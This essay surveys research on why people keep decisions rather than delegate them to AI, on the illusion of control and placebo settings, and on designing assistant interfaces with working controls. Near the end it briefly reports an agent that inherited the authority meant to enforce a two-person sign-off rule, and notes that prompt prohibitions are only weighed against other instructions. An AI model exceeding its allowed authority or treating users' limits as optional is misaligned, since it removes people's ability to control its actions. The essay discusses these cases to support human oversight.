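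The subject of the decision probably matters too. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents trusted AI least with mental health and most with learning and travel. Many of Kaiser and colleagues' situations involved serious risks, and people may want a human to answer for the result when lives or livelihoods are at stake. But the subject alone can't explain people's preferences, because hiring was one of the two tasks in which Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants preferred the AI. Those participants were deciding about other people, unlike the workers, who were being judged themselves.

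On this evidence, people who have the right to make a decision often keep it when they would do better to delegate, whether to a human or an AI. They tend to be somewhat more willing to delegate to an AI. People subject to someone else's decision tend to want a human to make it. The first conclusion depends mostly on one pair of laboratory experiments, so further experiments could easily change it.

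### The premium that nobody has measured

No experiment so far shows how much people would pay to keep a decision from a capable AI if the result would be equally good either way. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf come close, but their AI was better than the participants, so people lost money by under-using it. They could have under-used it because they were overconfident or didn't believe the figures on its performance. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' shapes task has the same problem, since the researchers didn't ask participants whether they believed the algorithm's success rate.

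A capable AI usually produces a better result, which makes B negative by an amount that depends on what each person believes. Freundt and colleagues avoided this problem with a human delegate by offering two lotteries that the participant liked equally, which sets B to zero. An AI could replace the human delegate, but its ability would make no difference because there would be no better lottery for it to find. The experiment would show whether people mind an AI choosing for them, but not whether they mind less when it is good at choosing.

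Bartling and colleagues' method could deal with this, because it measures how good a delegate must be before a person will hand over the decision. For an AI with a known success rate, the extra success that people demand before delegating would measure d. Ferreira and colleagues used the method with a bot, but the bot had no skill.

The closest thing to a test with equal results may be a project by the economist Lara Suraci and colleagues including Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer. According to *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, from the Swiss economics institute TWI, participants could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. One algorithm picked the lottery with the highest average payoff, and most people were happy to delegate to it from the start. Another used the participant's previous choices to try to pick what they would have chosen, while avoiding clear mistakes. Noticeably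 fewer people delegated to that one.

An algorithm that copies a person's taste perfectly saves her only a little time, so a small wish to choose is enough to make her keep the decision, even though such an algorithm would seem to respect her more than one that maximizes the average payoff. The payoff-maximizing algorithm offers her something she may not be able to work out herself, and that can outweigh her wish to choose.

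A less interesting explanation is that people doubted an algorithm could learn their taste. Participants were more likely to give up on the imitating algorithm after it had earned them nothing, but this wasn't true of the other algorithm. That looks like doubt, although the researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as a main cause of the difference. Because participants only said yes or no to an algorithm, the study also doesn't show how much money they would give up to keep choosing. And because it compared two algorithms, it doesn't show whether they would have kept the choice from a human who knew their taste just as well.

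## Can people feel in control without having any?

The investor turned down his bank's free fund-picking program, and the bank would have to pay him to change his mind. Adding a fake slider, running from "cautious" to "bold", would be cheaper. The program would pick the same fund wherever he set the slider, but he might feel he had made the choice and accept the program without being paid.

The slider would raise his felt control, which is how much influence he believes he has over the result. His effective control, which is how much the result changes when he chooses differently, would stay at zero. He would earn more on average than if he picked a fund himself. But he had been willing to give up that extra money to make the decision, and the slider would only let him think he had made it.

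### Langer's lottery tickets

Much of the research on misplaced feelings of control uses games of chance, because nobody can influence the odds in them. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". Langer predicted that people would have this illusion when a game of chance had features of a game of skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity and involvement.

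*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) recounts Langer's best-known experiment, in which 53 office workers each paid $1 for a lottery ticket. The tickets were cards with pictures of football players. Langer let 27 workers choose their card and gave the other 26 a card that matched one somebody had chosen. Just before the draw, she asked how much they would sell their tickets for. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. The prize was the $53 they had paid in, so each ticket was worth $1 on average.

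Another of her experiments tested the effect of involvement. Some participants learned their ticket's three numbers one at a time over several days, while others learned all three at once. Langer then offered to swap the ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. In the first group, 64% kept their ticket, compared with 32% in the second. The first group was also more confident of winning.

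The selling prices are weaker evidence of an illusion than they look. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that the workers may have picked players they liked, or may have expected to regret selling a ticket that went on to win. Either reason would make people want to keep a ticket without making them think it was more likely to win.

### A test with a bomb and two dice

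*Click'n'Roll* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2016) tested for the illusion of control in an experiment with real payments. The 331 participants, mainly students in Jena, Germany, each saw 100 boxes and decided how many to collect. Each box paid 10 cents, but one contained a bomb, and anyone who had collected it earned nothing. After everyone had decided, a roll of two ten-sided dice determined which box held the bomb. Someone who collected 50 boxes had a 50% chance of earning €5.

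In the basic version, the computer collected a box every second until the participant pressed a stop button, and an experimenter rolled the dice. In two others, participants rolled the dice themselves, and in one of these they could practice beforehand. In a fourth, participants clicked to collect each box. Anyone who felt in control should have collected more boxes or overestimated their chance of avoiding the bomb.

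| Version | Average boxes collected | Average chance of avoiding the bomb | Average chance participants stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 49.2 | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Participants roll the dice | 50.3 | 49.7% | 50.6% |
| Participants practice, then roll | 49.2 | 50.8% | 51.1% |
| Participants click each box | 47.1 | 52.9% | 51.1% |

None of the differences between the versions was statistically significant. Each group had 62 to 93 people, so the experiment could have missed an effect of three or four boxes, but it would probably have detected a large illusion of control.

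### Why the results differ

Filippin and Crosetto suggest that people may show the illusion in imaginary choices but lose it when mistakes cost them money. They didn't test this, and it doesn't fit Langer's office workers, who showed the illusion after paying for real tickets. Klusowski and colleagues also used real bets. They kept the bets to 50 cents or less because earlier research had found the illusion more often at small stakes, but they still found almost no sign of it.

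Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants in total. In one, participants could bet on a number from 1 to 6 that they had either chosen or received at random. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, both groups bet 18 cents on average. When the numbers had different known chances, from 10% to 60%, those who chose bet 25 cents and the others bet 20 cents. In this experiment, choosing made people more confident only when it gave them some control over their odds.

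Some later experiments seemed to show an illusion of control. When one of three identical boxes contained a prize, people who had chosen their box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, compared with 32.1% among people who had received theirs at random. About three-quarters of the participants correctly put the chance at one in three. The rest may have already believed that one box, say the middle one, was luckier, and those who could choose took it. To check this, Klusowski and colleagues asked some people for their estimates before anyone had a box, and concluded that choosing had not created the belief.

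Clark and Wohl accept this result but think much of Langer's idea still holds. Lottery players often pick family birthdays or avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6, so they already believe that some numbers are better. Choosing their own numbers lets them act on that belief.

Participants' understanding of the odds may also matter. Filippin and Crosetto's participants had to answer questions about the odds correctly before starting, including whether the bomb's position depended on how many boxes they collected. People rarely get such a quiz before using a slot machine or an app. The Jena participants also played only once, so they could not mistake a lucky streak for skill. Langer and Roth (1975), in *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, found that the order of wins and losses in a game of chance affects how much control people feel, and a 2022 online replication found a smaller version of the same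 effect.

I think the claim that choosing makes people overrate their odds is weak when they understand the game. Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce Langer's findings in four experiments in 1995, according to the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). But people can enjoy taking part without believing that it helps. In Charness and Gneezy's experiment, few people would pay to roll the die, but 68% wanted to roll it when it was free. If people will pay little for control they know has no effect, a company that wants to profit from it has a reason to hide that it does nothing.

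### Settings that do nothing

Clark and Wohl describe slot machines with a button that stops the reels, although the machine has settled the result by the time the reels start to spin. Gamblers who win after pressing it can feel strongly that they caused the win.

Feeling in control can also help people who have no actual control. Clark and Wohl cite an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Researchers gave patients a dial and told them it could reduce the gas. The dial did nothing, but these patients had significantly less anxiety and fewer symptoms of panic.

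Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *The Illusion of Control*, ran an interview study and an online study in which people used an experimental social media feed with or without control settings. One setting was a slider for the popularity of posts, and some participants got a placebo version that put the posts in random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The placebo slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, compared with a feed that had no setting. People often blamed themselves when the posts didn't match what they had asked for.

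Three members of that team helped run a larger test, which had much weaker results. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a feed of Twitter posts for 60 seconds. Some had no setting, some had a working popularity slider, some had a slider that only shuffled the posts, and some had a button that swapped the first two threads. Participants then rated how satisfied and in control they felt. The largest estimated difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on a 7-point scale.

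Only about 30% of the people with a slider used it, which partly explains the small average effect. Those who did probably felt a little more in control and, as a result, a little more satisfied. The placebo slider raised the chance of a high rating for control from about 8% to 12%, an increase at least as large as the working slider's. This suggests that users could not tell from their feeling of control which slider worked. But people chose whether to use the slider, and those who expected it to help may have been more inclined to feel in control.

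Hsu and colleagues also tested Twitter users with their own feeds, and again found little effect. They think the 2018 result may have differed because of how many posts people could see. The earlier feed showed only 10 posts at a time, so moving the slider was the only way to see others, while Hsu's participants could keep scrolling. If this is right, the 2018 placebo gave people no control over popularity but did give them control over whether they saw new posts, and part of the extra satisfaction came from that.

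Satisfaction is also a poor guide to effective control because people may not prefer the change with the clearest effects. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) found that small changes to TikTok's feed can support people's sense of agency, but the change participants liked most, dividing the feed into pages, had subtler measured effects.

### Working controls that reassure too much

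Even a control that works can increase people's sense of control more than their actual control. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein studied what they called the control paradox in privacy. According to a summary by Hsu and colleagues, people who had more detailed control over sharing their information chose to share more of it.

A privacy setting can leave people more exposed if it makes them feel safe enough to share more. In an example with invented numbers, a woman posts 10 photos, and each has a 10% chance of reaching somebody she would rather keep it from, so she can expect one unwanted viewing. The site then adds a setting that reduces the chance to 6%. She feels safer and posts 20 photos, so she can now expect 1.2 unwanted viewings.

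A user who shares more photos because she has a privacy setting isn't necessarily making a mistake, since she may enjoy sharing them enough to accept the risk. She is making one if she thinks the setting protects her from more than it does. Facebook, for example, had a "Friends Only" sharing setting but still passed data to outside apps that those friends used, so users had much less control over which companies saw their posts than over which people did. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

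### Do an AI's reasons make people feel less in control?

Designers often have AI assistants explain their recommendations, partly so that people can judge the advice for themselves. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of autonomy. They gave 557 business students ten workplace decisions, such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier. For each decision, half saw only a brief AI recommendation, and the others saw the same recommendation with six to eight reasons. After each decision, students rated statements such as "I would have control over the final outcome".

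Students who saw the detailed reasons felt slightly less autonomous, averaging 3.73 out of 5 compared with 3.84. Margondai and colleagues report results for six of the ten decisions. Students who saw the detailed reasons felt less autonomous in all six, but the difference was significant in only two. At the end of the session, both groups gave similar ratings for how autonomous they felt when working with AI in general.

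A tenth of a point is a small effect. Margondai and colleagues also report that the effect reversed among students who scored high on openness to experience, but the reversal was only 0.06 points and could easily be chance. They suggest that a long list of reasons can make people feel that the AI has already done the thinking and that they are only approving the result.

The students may have been right to feel less in control when they got detailed reasons. Margondai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If the same happened here, the detailed reasons also lowered the students' effective control, and the students partly noticed. The experiment can't show this because it measured only felt control. A company could raise its users' felt control by removing the reasons, but users would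 then have less information to draw on if they wanted to disagree.

### Who decides when the assistant sets the menu?

Aghion and Tirole, whose model Fehr and colleagues adapted for their card game, distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is control over the decision in practice. Park (2026) explains in *Behavioural feasible set* that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative.

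In the card game, a principal can keep formal authority over the decision while her agent effectively makes it. Suppose she finds none of the face-down cards, while he finds them all. The red card would give her 40 points, but he recommends the blue card, which gives him 40 and her 35. She doesn't know where the red card is, so she does best to follow his advice rather than take the face-up card for 10 points.

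Park argues that an AI system that proposes the options can gain real authority in the same way, even if managers still approve the result. Suppose the investor's bank replaces its program with an assistant that goes through 1,000 funds and shows him three to choose from. He approves one, and the bank buys nothing without his approval.

The assistant has removed 997 of the 1,000 funds, using a standard of suitability that the investor may not know, and has written the descriptions of the three that remain. He then compares them using mostly the information it gave him. How much his choice matters depends on which three he sees. In this example, each of the 1,000 funds would earn him between £30 and £70.

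| What the three funds would earn | Most his choice can change | Loss compared with the best fund |
|---|---|---|
| £50, £51, £52 | £2 | £18 |
| £68, £69, £70 | £2 | £0 |
| £30, £50, £70 | £40 | £0 |

The losses assume that he picks the best fund on the menu. In the top row, his choice makes a difference of up to £2, while the assistant's choice of menu has cost him £18. He has all the formal authority, but the assistant has most of the real authority. In the middle row, he has no more control, but he loses nothing because all three funds are excellent. In the bottom row, he has a lot of control, though he could lose £40 if he misjudged the funds.

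He can also reject the menu and look for the £70 fund himself. If he values the time this would take at £25, he would be left with £45, so he is better off approving the £52 fund. If the bank gave him a good search tool and the search took only £5 worth of his time, he would be left with £65 and should refuse. His right to refuse gives him real authority only if he can find out what he is missing without too much effort.

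How often people reject an assistant's suggestions is a poor measure of who decides. Players in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining game mostly submitted the adviser's offers unchanged, but some may have checked each offer and found it good, while others may have clicked without reading.

Some of the real authority may belong to the company that made the assistant. Park tested whether AI models would reverse a recommendation in business dilemmas when the situation gave them a legitimate reason to. Meta's Llama model was much less able to do so after the training that companies use to instill values such as safety and honesty. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. A user who rewrites his instructions may therefore get much the same advice. But in these dilemmas a business goal conflicted with values that the companies train for, so some of the rigidity is intended, and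 a model might be more flexible about funds.

### What makes a control flattering

A control is flattering if it satisfies a person's wish to decide something but their choice has little effect on it. The disconnected slider is an extreme case. The investor feels he is deciding how boldly to invest, but his setting changes nothing. The top menu in the table is a milder case. He feels he is choosing a fund from the whole market, where earnings differ by up to £40, but his choice can change his earnings by only £2, or 5% of that range.

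Whether a choice is flattering depends on what the person is supposed to be deciding. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, people paid to choose between two lotteries they liked equally. That choice wasn't flattering, because it fully determined which lottery they got. Letting the investor pick the color of the bank's app isn't flattering either if he wants to pick a color, but it would be if the bank used it to make him feel in charge of his money.

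Designers can give users a false sense of control without meaning to deceive them. A bank's assistant may offer an investor three almost identical funds because it was programmed to find the three best. Users don't have to be mistaken either, since people like to roll a die themselves even when they know it won't help them. But an investor would probably pay much less for a slider if he knew that it did nothing.

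Flattering controls don't always hurt people financially, as the menu of three excellent funds shows. But they are a problem in an interface meant to preserve the user's judgment, because that judgment has little effect on the result and he gets little feedback that could improve it. Asking him whether he feels in control won't reveal this. The bank would have to change only his choice and see how much the result changes.

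## How can an interface respect the wish to decide without flattering it?

Suppose the investor's bank replaces the slider with real control. Each month, its assistant sends him a 40-page comparison of funds and buys nothing until he has worked through it. He would probably stop opening the emails, because he wanted only the final say on his fund, which takes a few seconds.

Many people seem to want the final say without the work before it. One player in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining game praised the adviser because "I still have full control", although the adviser had drafted the moves and most players submitted them unchanged. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48% of the written answers, and in about a quarter they asked for both that and help or collaboration. One person wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and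 review major changes".

Wheeler and colleagues open their paper with an imagined user, Maya, whose AI agent has drafted a reply to her landlord, rebooked a flight, found a forgotten subscription and suggested a dinner recipe. She approves all four with a tap before she finishes her coffee. She has the final say on each but uses almost no judgment. That may be fine for a recipe, but it is a problem for an interface meant to preserve judgment, because the wish to decide may motivate people to press "approve" but not to think about what they are approving.

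### When choosing makes people work harder

Thinking takes effort, so a designer needs to know when having a choice makes people more willing to put effort in. Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017) tested this in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*. Students at Rutgers University played a video game in which they charged a weapon by pressing a key repeatedly before time ran out. Some weapons needed 11 to 20 presses and others 21 to 30, and the students had to work out from the colors which weapons needed more.

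On some turns the game assigned a weapon, and on others the student chose between two. Some choices were empty because both weapons came from the same effort range. In others, one weapon needed more presses, so a student could save work by choosing well.

In two of the experiments, with 34 and 33 students, every choice was empty, and choosing made no difference to how much students liked the weapons or how often they charged them in time. When all the weapons were easy, for example, students succeeded 94.2% of the time after a choice and 95% without one.

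In another experiment, 33 students got a mixture of real and empty choices. With the hard weapons, they succeeded 95.5% of the time after an empty choice and 93.6% with no choice. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues conclude that people may need real control for choice to help them through an effortful task, and that a few real choices can make empty ones motivating too.

The evidence for this is weak. The comparison leaves out the turns with real choices, and the full comparison found no significant differences. Students did no better after real choices than after empty ones, and they didn't like the weapons any more. On average, an empty choice raised success by 1.7 points in the experiment that included real choices and by 0.2 points in the similar one that didn't. With about 33 students in each, that gap could easily be due to chance. Tapping a key is also a poor substitute for thinking about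 a decision, and Sullivan-Toole and colleagues suggest testing mental effort next.

If the pattern holds for mental effort, people won't work harder for a choice that changes nothing. An assistant that made the investor rank his priorities and then showed him the same three funds regardless of his ranking would waste his effort. The result also gives companies a reason to mix a few working controls with many that do nothing, because users might then value them all. So designers should check separately that each control works.

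### Three checks for a control

The earlier findings suggest three questions to ask about any control:

- **Effect:** Does changing it change the result?
- **Prediction:** Can the user predict how?
- **Return:** Is taking a decision back as easy as handing it over?

The bank can check, without involving the investor, whether the setting affects which fund the program picks. It could take 200 past sessions, change the setting from "cautious" to "bold" in each, and count how often the program picks a different fund.

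Written instructions need the same check, because a model may not be able to act on them. Park works out how far an instruction must move a model to reverse its recommendation. Suppose that without any special instruction the model recommends one of two options with probability p, which is above ½. To bring that probability down to ½, the instruction has to shift the model's behavior by at least:

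distance = −½ ln [4p(1 − p)]

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when the instruction changes nothing. It is 0.51 if the model recommends the option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. According to Park, the company's training caps the distance that a user's instructions can move the model, so users may be unable to override strong defaults. The assistant may still recommend the cautious fund to an investor who writes that he can live with short-term losses. The bank could check this by asking the assistant the same question many times, with and without his instruction.

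A control can have an effect that users can't predict. The placebo sliders that shuffled people's social media posts did change what they saw, but not in the way the label described. Suppose a person is equally likely to want either of two options. If her setting always gets her the one she wants, Neri and Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom, F, is 1. If it does so only three times in four, F is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5), or about 0.19. A control that fails a quarter of the time therefore gives her less than a fifth of the freedom of one that always works. Designers can test whether a setting is predictable by asking users what it will do before they see the result.

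People can do a lot of damage with controls whose effects they can't predict. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a jammed valve was letting cooling water drain away. The control room did not directly show the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

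For the return check, a designer can count the steps needed to hand over a decision and to take it back. If the investor can hand over all his fund choices with one tap but needs a phone call and three working days to get them back, the bank's interface fails. It also fails if keeping a choice takes one tap and delegating it takes ten screens. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) argues that users need to be able to limit an agent beforehand, stop it while it runs and reverse what it did, and that existing controls offer little between full operation and none. To take a decision back, the investor also needs to know such things as what the assistant bought and why.

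These checks are inferred from the evidence and are not an established test. A control can also pass all of them without making anyone think. For example, an "approve" button on a good fund has a predictable effect, and the investor may be able to undo it with another tap. The checks only rule out flattery. Whether he uses his judgment depends on which decisions the interface gives him, and when.

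### Deciding which decisions to ask about

An assistant that asks about everything will teach its user to approve everything, so one option is to let the user keep some types of decision and leave the rest to the assistant. Part of the support for this comes from *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), in which 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, a working AI agent that can read files and send messages. They had it find a payment deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule, and check which file to submit for a grade.

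After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5. They trusted it least with the email (3.10), which was also the task where they most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65). The submission check had the highest stakes but didn't produce the same reaction. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people want to approve actions that they can't undo and that others will see.

The study was too small to separate these reasons. The email task was the only one of the five in which the agent's action affected another person. In the submission task, it only checked files. The students may simply have minded an agent acting instead of advising. They also worked with invented documents and a test email account, so they had little to lose.

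The survey by Wheeler and colleagues suggests that areas of life such as "health" or "work" are too broad for dividing decisions between the user and the assistant. Requests for the AI to carry out the task made up 77% of answers about scheduling appointments, while requests for help or support made up 92% of answers about emotional distress. It might be more useful to divide decisions by action, so that the assistant can search, compare and draft freely but must ask before it pays, sends or deletes anything.

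There is some direct evidence that people want to approve such actions, but we are inferring that dividing the work this way would lead to better decisions. It might leave the user with the wrong part of the task. If the investor approves only the final payment, the assistant has already made the choices that shaped it. A designer who cares about judgment should also have the assistant ask the investor about early steps that narrow the options, even though he could undo them.

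### Delegating until further notice

For decisions that a user doesn't want to think about, the interface could offer a standing delegation, in which the assistant makes every decision of a certain kind until the user withdraws permission. An investor, for example, might let the assistant reinvest dividends but not sell a fund.

Adam and colleagues, cited by Pochampally and colleagues, found that people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves, while delegation started by the system could provoke resistance. In Zhu and colleagues' game, most players used the delegate at least once, and they could go back to playing by hand at the next turn. People may accept a standing delegation more readily if they can revoke it, but this is an inference, since neither study tested one.

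The limits of a standing delegation have to hold even when the model would choose differently. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* notes that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. The bank should therefore put the ban on selling into the system that executes trades, where the assistant can't override it. Even this can fail. Amazon's cloud division had a rule requiring two people to sign off, but the agent inherited the authority that was supposed to enforce it.

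A revocable delegation may become permanent because nobody thinks about it again. The bank could make it expire after a year unless the investor renews it, though this will achieve little if he taps to renew without thinking.

### Time to object

Zhu and colleagues propose a "veto window" as a compromise between an adviser and a delegate. The assistant would queue its planned action and reasons, then go ahead unless the user objected in time. They hope this would keep the delegate's better results and restore some of the user's sense of control. They didn't test it, and the delegate's advantage was uncertain.

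The better evidence is for showing people an action before it happens. Pochampally and colleagues found that students regretted delegating when the agent acted without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. We would expect this if people value the right to decide for its own sake, although the students may also have worried about what the agent would do next time.

A veto does little good if the user rarely checks the assistant's decisions. Suppose an assistant makes 100 decisions, 12 of them wrong, and its user opens 20 of the previews and spots half the errors in those. On average, he will catch about 1.2 of the 12 errors. If he opens all 100, he might catch 6, but he will have done much of the work he meant to delegate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that checking every action would dilute the benefit, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) calls for delegation that people can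 oversee without constant supervision.

The assistant could instead hold only the actions that are hard to reverse or that it is unsure about, long enough for a busy person to see them. An email to a professor can usually wait an hour. In Zhu and colleagues' game, a turn lasted only a minute, and a veto window in a setting that fast would mostly give people a feeling of control.

### Asking what matters before showing the options

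An assistant that chooses which three funds to show an investor controls much of his decision. He could regain some control by first stating his criteria, such as low fees and no fund that has lost more than a fifth of its value in a year. The assistant would then use those criteria to choose the funds and tell him how the selection would have differed without them.

The case for asking first rests on research about making people think before they accept an AI's advice. According to Wheeler and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduce overreliance but make the tool less convenient or satisfying. The coach in Zhu and colleagues' game worked on a similar principle, but only 30.5% of players changed their draft offer after reading its comments.

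These tests covered related designs, so the claim that asking for criteria would work better is an inference. Criteria may work better because they take less effort than a full draft and leave the user less attached to a particular answer. But if Ferreira and colleagues are right that people want to carry out decisions they have already made, someone who has spent ten minutes on her criteria may also reject good suggestions that don't fit them.

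The criteria an investor writes must also affect which funds he is shown. If the same three funds appear whatever he writes, he has done extra work for a choice that has no effect.

### Showing what it costs to decide

An interface can tell people what they give up by keeping a decision. Suppose a buyer regularly chooses between two suppliers. She picks the better one 82% of the time, and an assistant does so 88% of the time. If a right choice is worth 100 points and a wrong one is worth nothing, she earns 82 points on average by deciding and 88 by delegating. By keeping the decision, she gives up 6 of the 88 points, or about 7%.

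Many people in the experiments gave up about that much. The average participant gave up at most 6 percentage points in the quiz experiment and about twice as much in the image task. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, 7% of the lottery's value would be about 92 points. More than a quarter of their participants would give up well over 92 points to choose, and just over half would give up something. So perhaps a third or more of people would knowingly keep a decision if it meant giving up as much as the buyer does.

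These premiums are a rough guide at best, because they come from lotteries, quizzes and abstract images, where people made a few choices for small sums. If the buyer makes 20 decisions a day for 250 days a year, her 6 points would mean 300 more wrong choices a year, and she might feel differently about that total than about a single choice. Unlike the people who chose between lotteries, she also knows her suppliers, gets better with practice, and has to explain her choices to a boss.

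The 6 points also apply only if either she or the assistant decides alone. Suppose she writes down her choice before she sees the assistant's, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then agree on the right supplier 72.2% of the time (0.82 × 0.88), agree on the wrong one 2.2% of the time, and disagree the other 25.7% of the time. If she reconsiders the disagreements and gets 70% of them right, her overall success rate is about 90%, better than the assistant's 88%. She matches the assistant if she gets about 62% of them right.

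This arrangement would let her keep using her judgment without worsening the results, but it depends on two optimistic assumptions. Hard cases are probably hard for both of them, so their mistakes will overlap and she will have fewer chances to correct the assistant. She would also have to be willing to change her mind, which the players in Zhu and colleagues' study seldom did after hearing from the coach. If she always stuck with her own choice, she would be back at 82%.

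Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's first experiment gives some support for showing people how well an algorithm performs. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting people form their own impression of an AI before showing them its track record, but didn't test this. The idea of showing a running comparison between the user and the assistant is a further inference.

Such a comparison needs a lot of data. After 50 decisions, the screen might show the buyer that she was right 41 times (82%) and the assistant 44 times (88%). But chance alone would often produce a gap that size, and at these rates the gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 280 decisions. For choices that people make rarely, such as hiring a manager, a company may never have enough data. Showing nothing would be better than showing a precise figure based on a handful of cases.

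### An experiment that would price a control

A company or research team could adapt Freundt and colleagues' method to measure how much people will pay for a particular control. Each participant would again have two lotteries she likes equally, but she would now choose between "I decide" and "the assistant decides". She would make this choice in every row of a list, with a different price for "I decide" in each row, some positive and some negative. The researchers would carry out her choice from one row, picked at random, which gives her a reason to answer every row honestly. The highest price at which she still picks "I decide" is what the control is worth to her.

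The researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. In the first, an AI assistant would choose if the participant didn't. In the second, a human stranger would choose instead, which would show whether people mind less when a machine chooses for them than when a person does. In the third, the assistant's choice would count even if the participant clicked "I decide". Everyone would know from the start that some people's buttons didn't work, so the researchers wouldn't have to lie. After stating their prices, participants would learn whether their own button worked and state their prices again.

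The prices people offer after learning that the button is disconnected matter most for the question of flattery. If their offers fall from 50 points to 5, the company would have been charging them about 45 points for a mistaken belief. If they still offer 50, they enjoy clicking, and the company could fairly offer them the button as long as it told them the truth.

Judging by the wide margin of error in Freundt and colleagues' comparison between a stranger and a coin, the experiment would need about 475 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they found (34 points).

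The researchers would need a second part for cases like the buyer's, where the assistant is more skilled than the user. Participants would do a task with right and wrong answers, learn their own success rate, and state how often the assistant would have to be right before they let it decide. Someone who is right 82% of the time and demands 88% is giving up as much as 6 percentage points of accuracy to keep the decision. Overconfidence could still inflate this gap, so the researchers should also ask people how often they expect to be right.

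### Objections

A company that learns how much people like to decide could use this to keep them in its app. It might ask them to approve trivial matters many times a day, or charge them for choosing. The three checks would expose controls that do nothing, but they wouldn't stop a company from offering too many that work. A product that keeps asking for decisions that hardly matter to the user is a better sign of trouble. A company could also judge its designers by the quality of users' decisions instead of the number, although its income may depend on the number.

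Showing people what they give up by deciding for themselves can also steer them. "Deciding yourself costs 7%" makes delegation look like the sensible choice, and it leaves out anything the user gains from practice or enjoys about deciding. In the quiz experiment, people gave up least when they could see both chances side by side, which suggests that such figures strongly influence their choices. But hiding the figures steers people too, because they may then keep a decision without knowing what they give up. It seems fairer to show both success rates, how uncertain they are, and some cases where the user was right and the assistant wrong, and to let people turn the display off.

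Other people would rather not decide at all. Cass Sunstein (2014), a legal scholar and co-author of the shapes experiment, argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that insisting that people choose when they would prefer not to may be paternalistic. An interface that requires users to write a draft before every answer would impose on the many people who would pay to have somebody else choose.

Sunstein thinks the right arrangement depends largely on the costs of decisions and the costs of errors. Suppose each wrong choice costs the buyer £10 and each decision takes three minutes of her time, valued at £18 an hour. Deciding for herself costs her, on average, 60p in extra errors and 90p in time, or £1.50 altogether. If making the decision herself and the practice it gives her are together worth less than that to her, she should delegate.

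Sunstein's solution, in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* (2017), is "simplified active choosing", which asks people to choose but lets them opt out in favor of a default. An assistant could ask for the buyer's criteria and also offer a button labeled "use your own judgment". Sunstein also accepts that people learn and develop their preferences by choosing, which can count against letting them opt out. This is close to Mill's muscle argument, and it is strongest where other people depend on the skill. A hospital that makes its doctors reach a diagnosis before they see the AI's is protecting its patients, so the charge of paternalism toward the doctors is much weaker.

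The most serious objection is that keeping a person in charge may leave them with the blame. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is held responsible when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology by taking the blame.

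Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but managers had also put off repairs to a pipe that had been clogging for weeks, and the control room's design had misled the operators. Elish argues that news coverage focused on the operators and overlooked the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what they could do.

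A veto window could put an ordinary user in the same position. The man who catches 1.2 of his assistant's 12 mistakes has formally let the other 10.8 through, and his employer could hold him responsible for those. The experiments on shifting blame suggest that other people may well blame him too. Park makes a similar point about managers, who remain accountable for decisions even though the companies that make the models limit what the AI will recommend.

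A company can reduce this danger by keeping a record of which options the assistant showed, which it left out, how long the user had to object, and whether he could have reversed the result. An investigator could then judge how much the user really controlled the decision. But the record helps only if the people who assign blame look at it, and a company that profits from having a human name on each decision has little reason to show it to them. If a control fails the checks, it is more honest to remove it and tell the user that the assistant made the decision.
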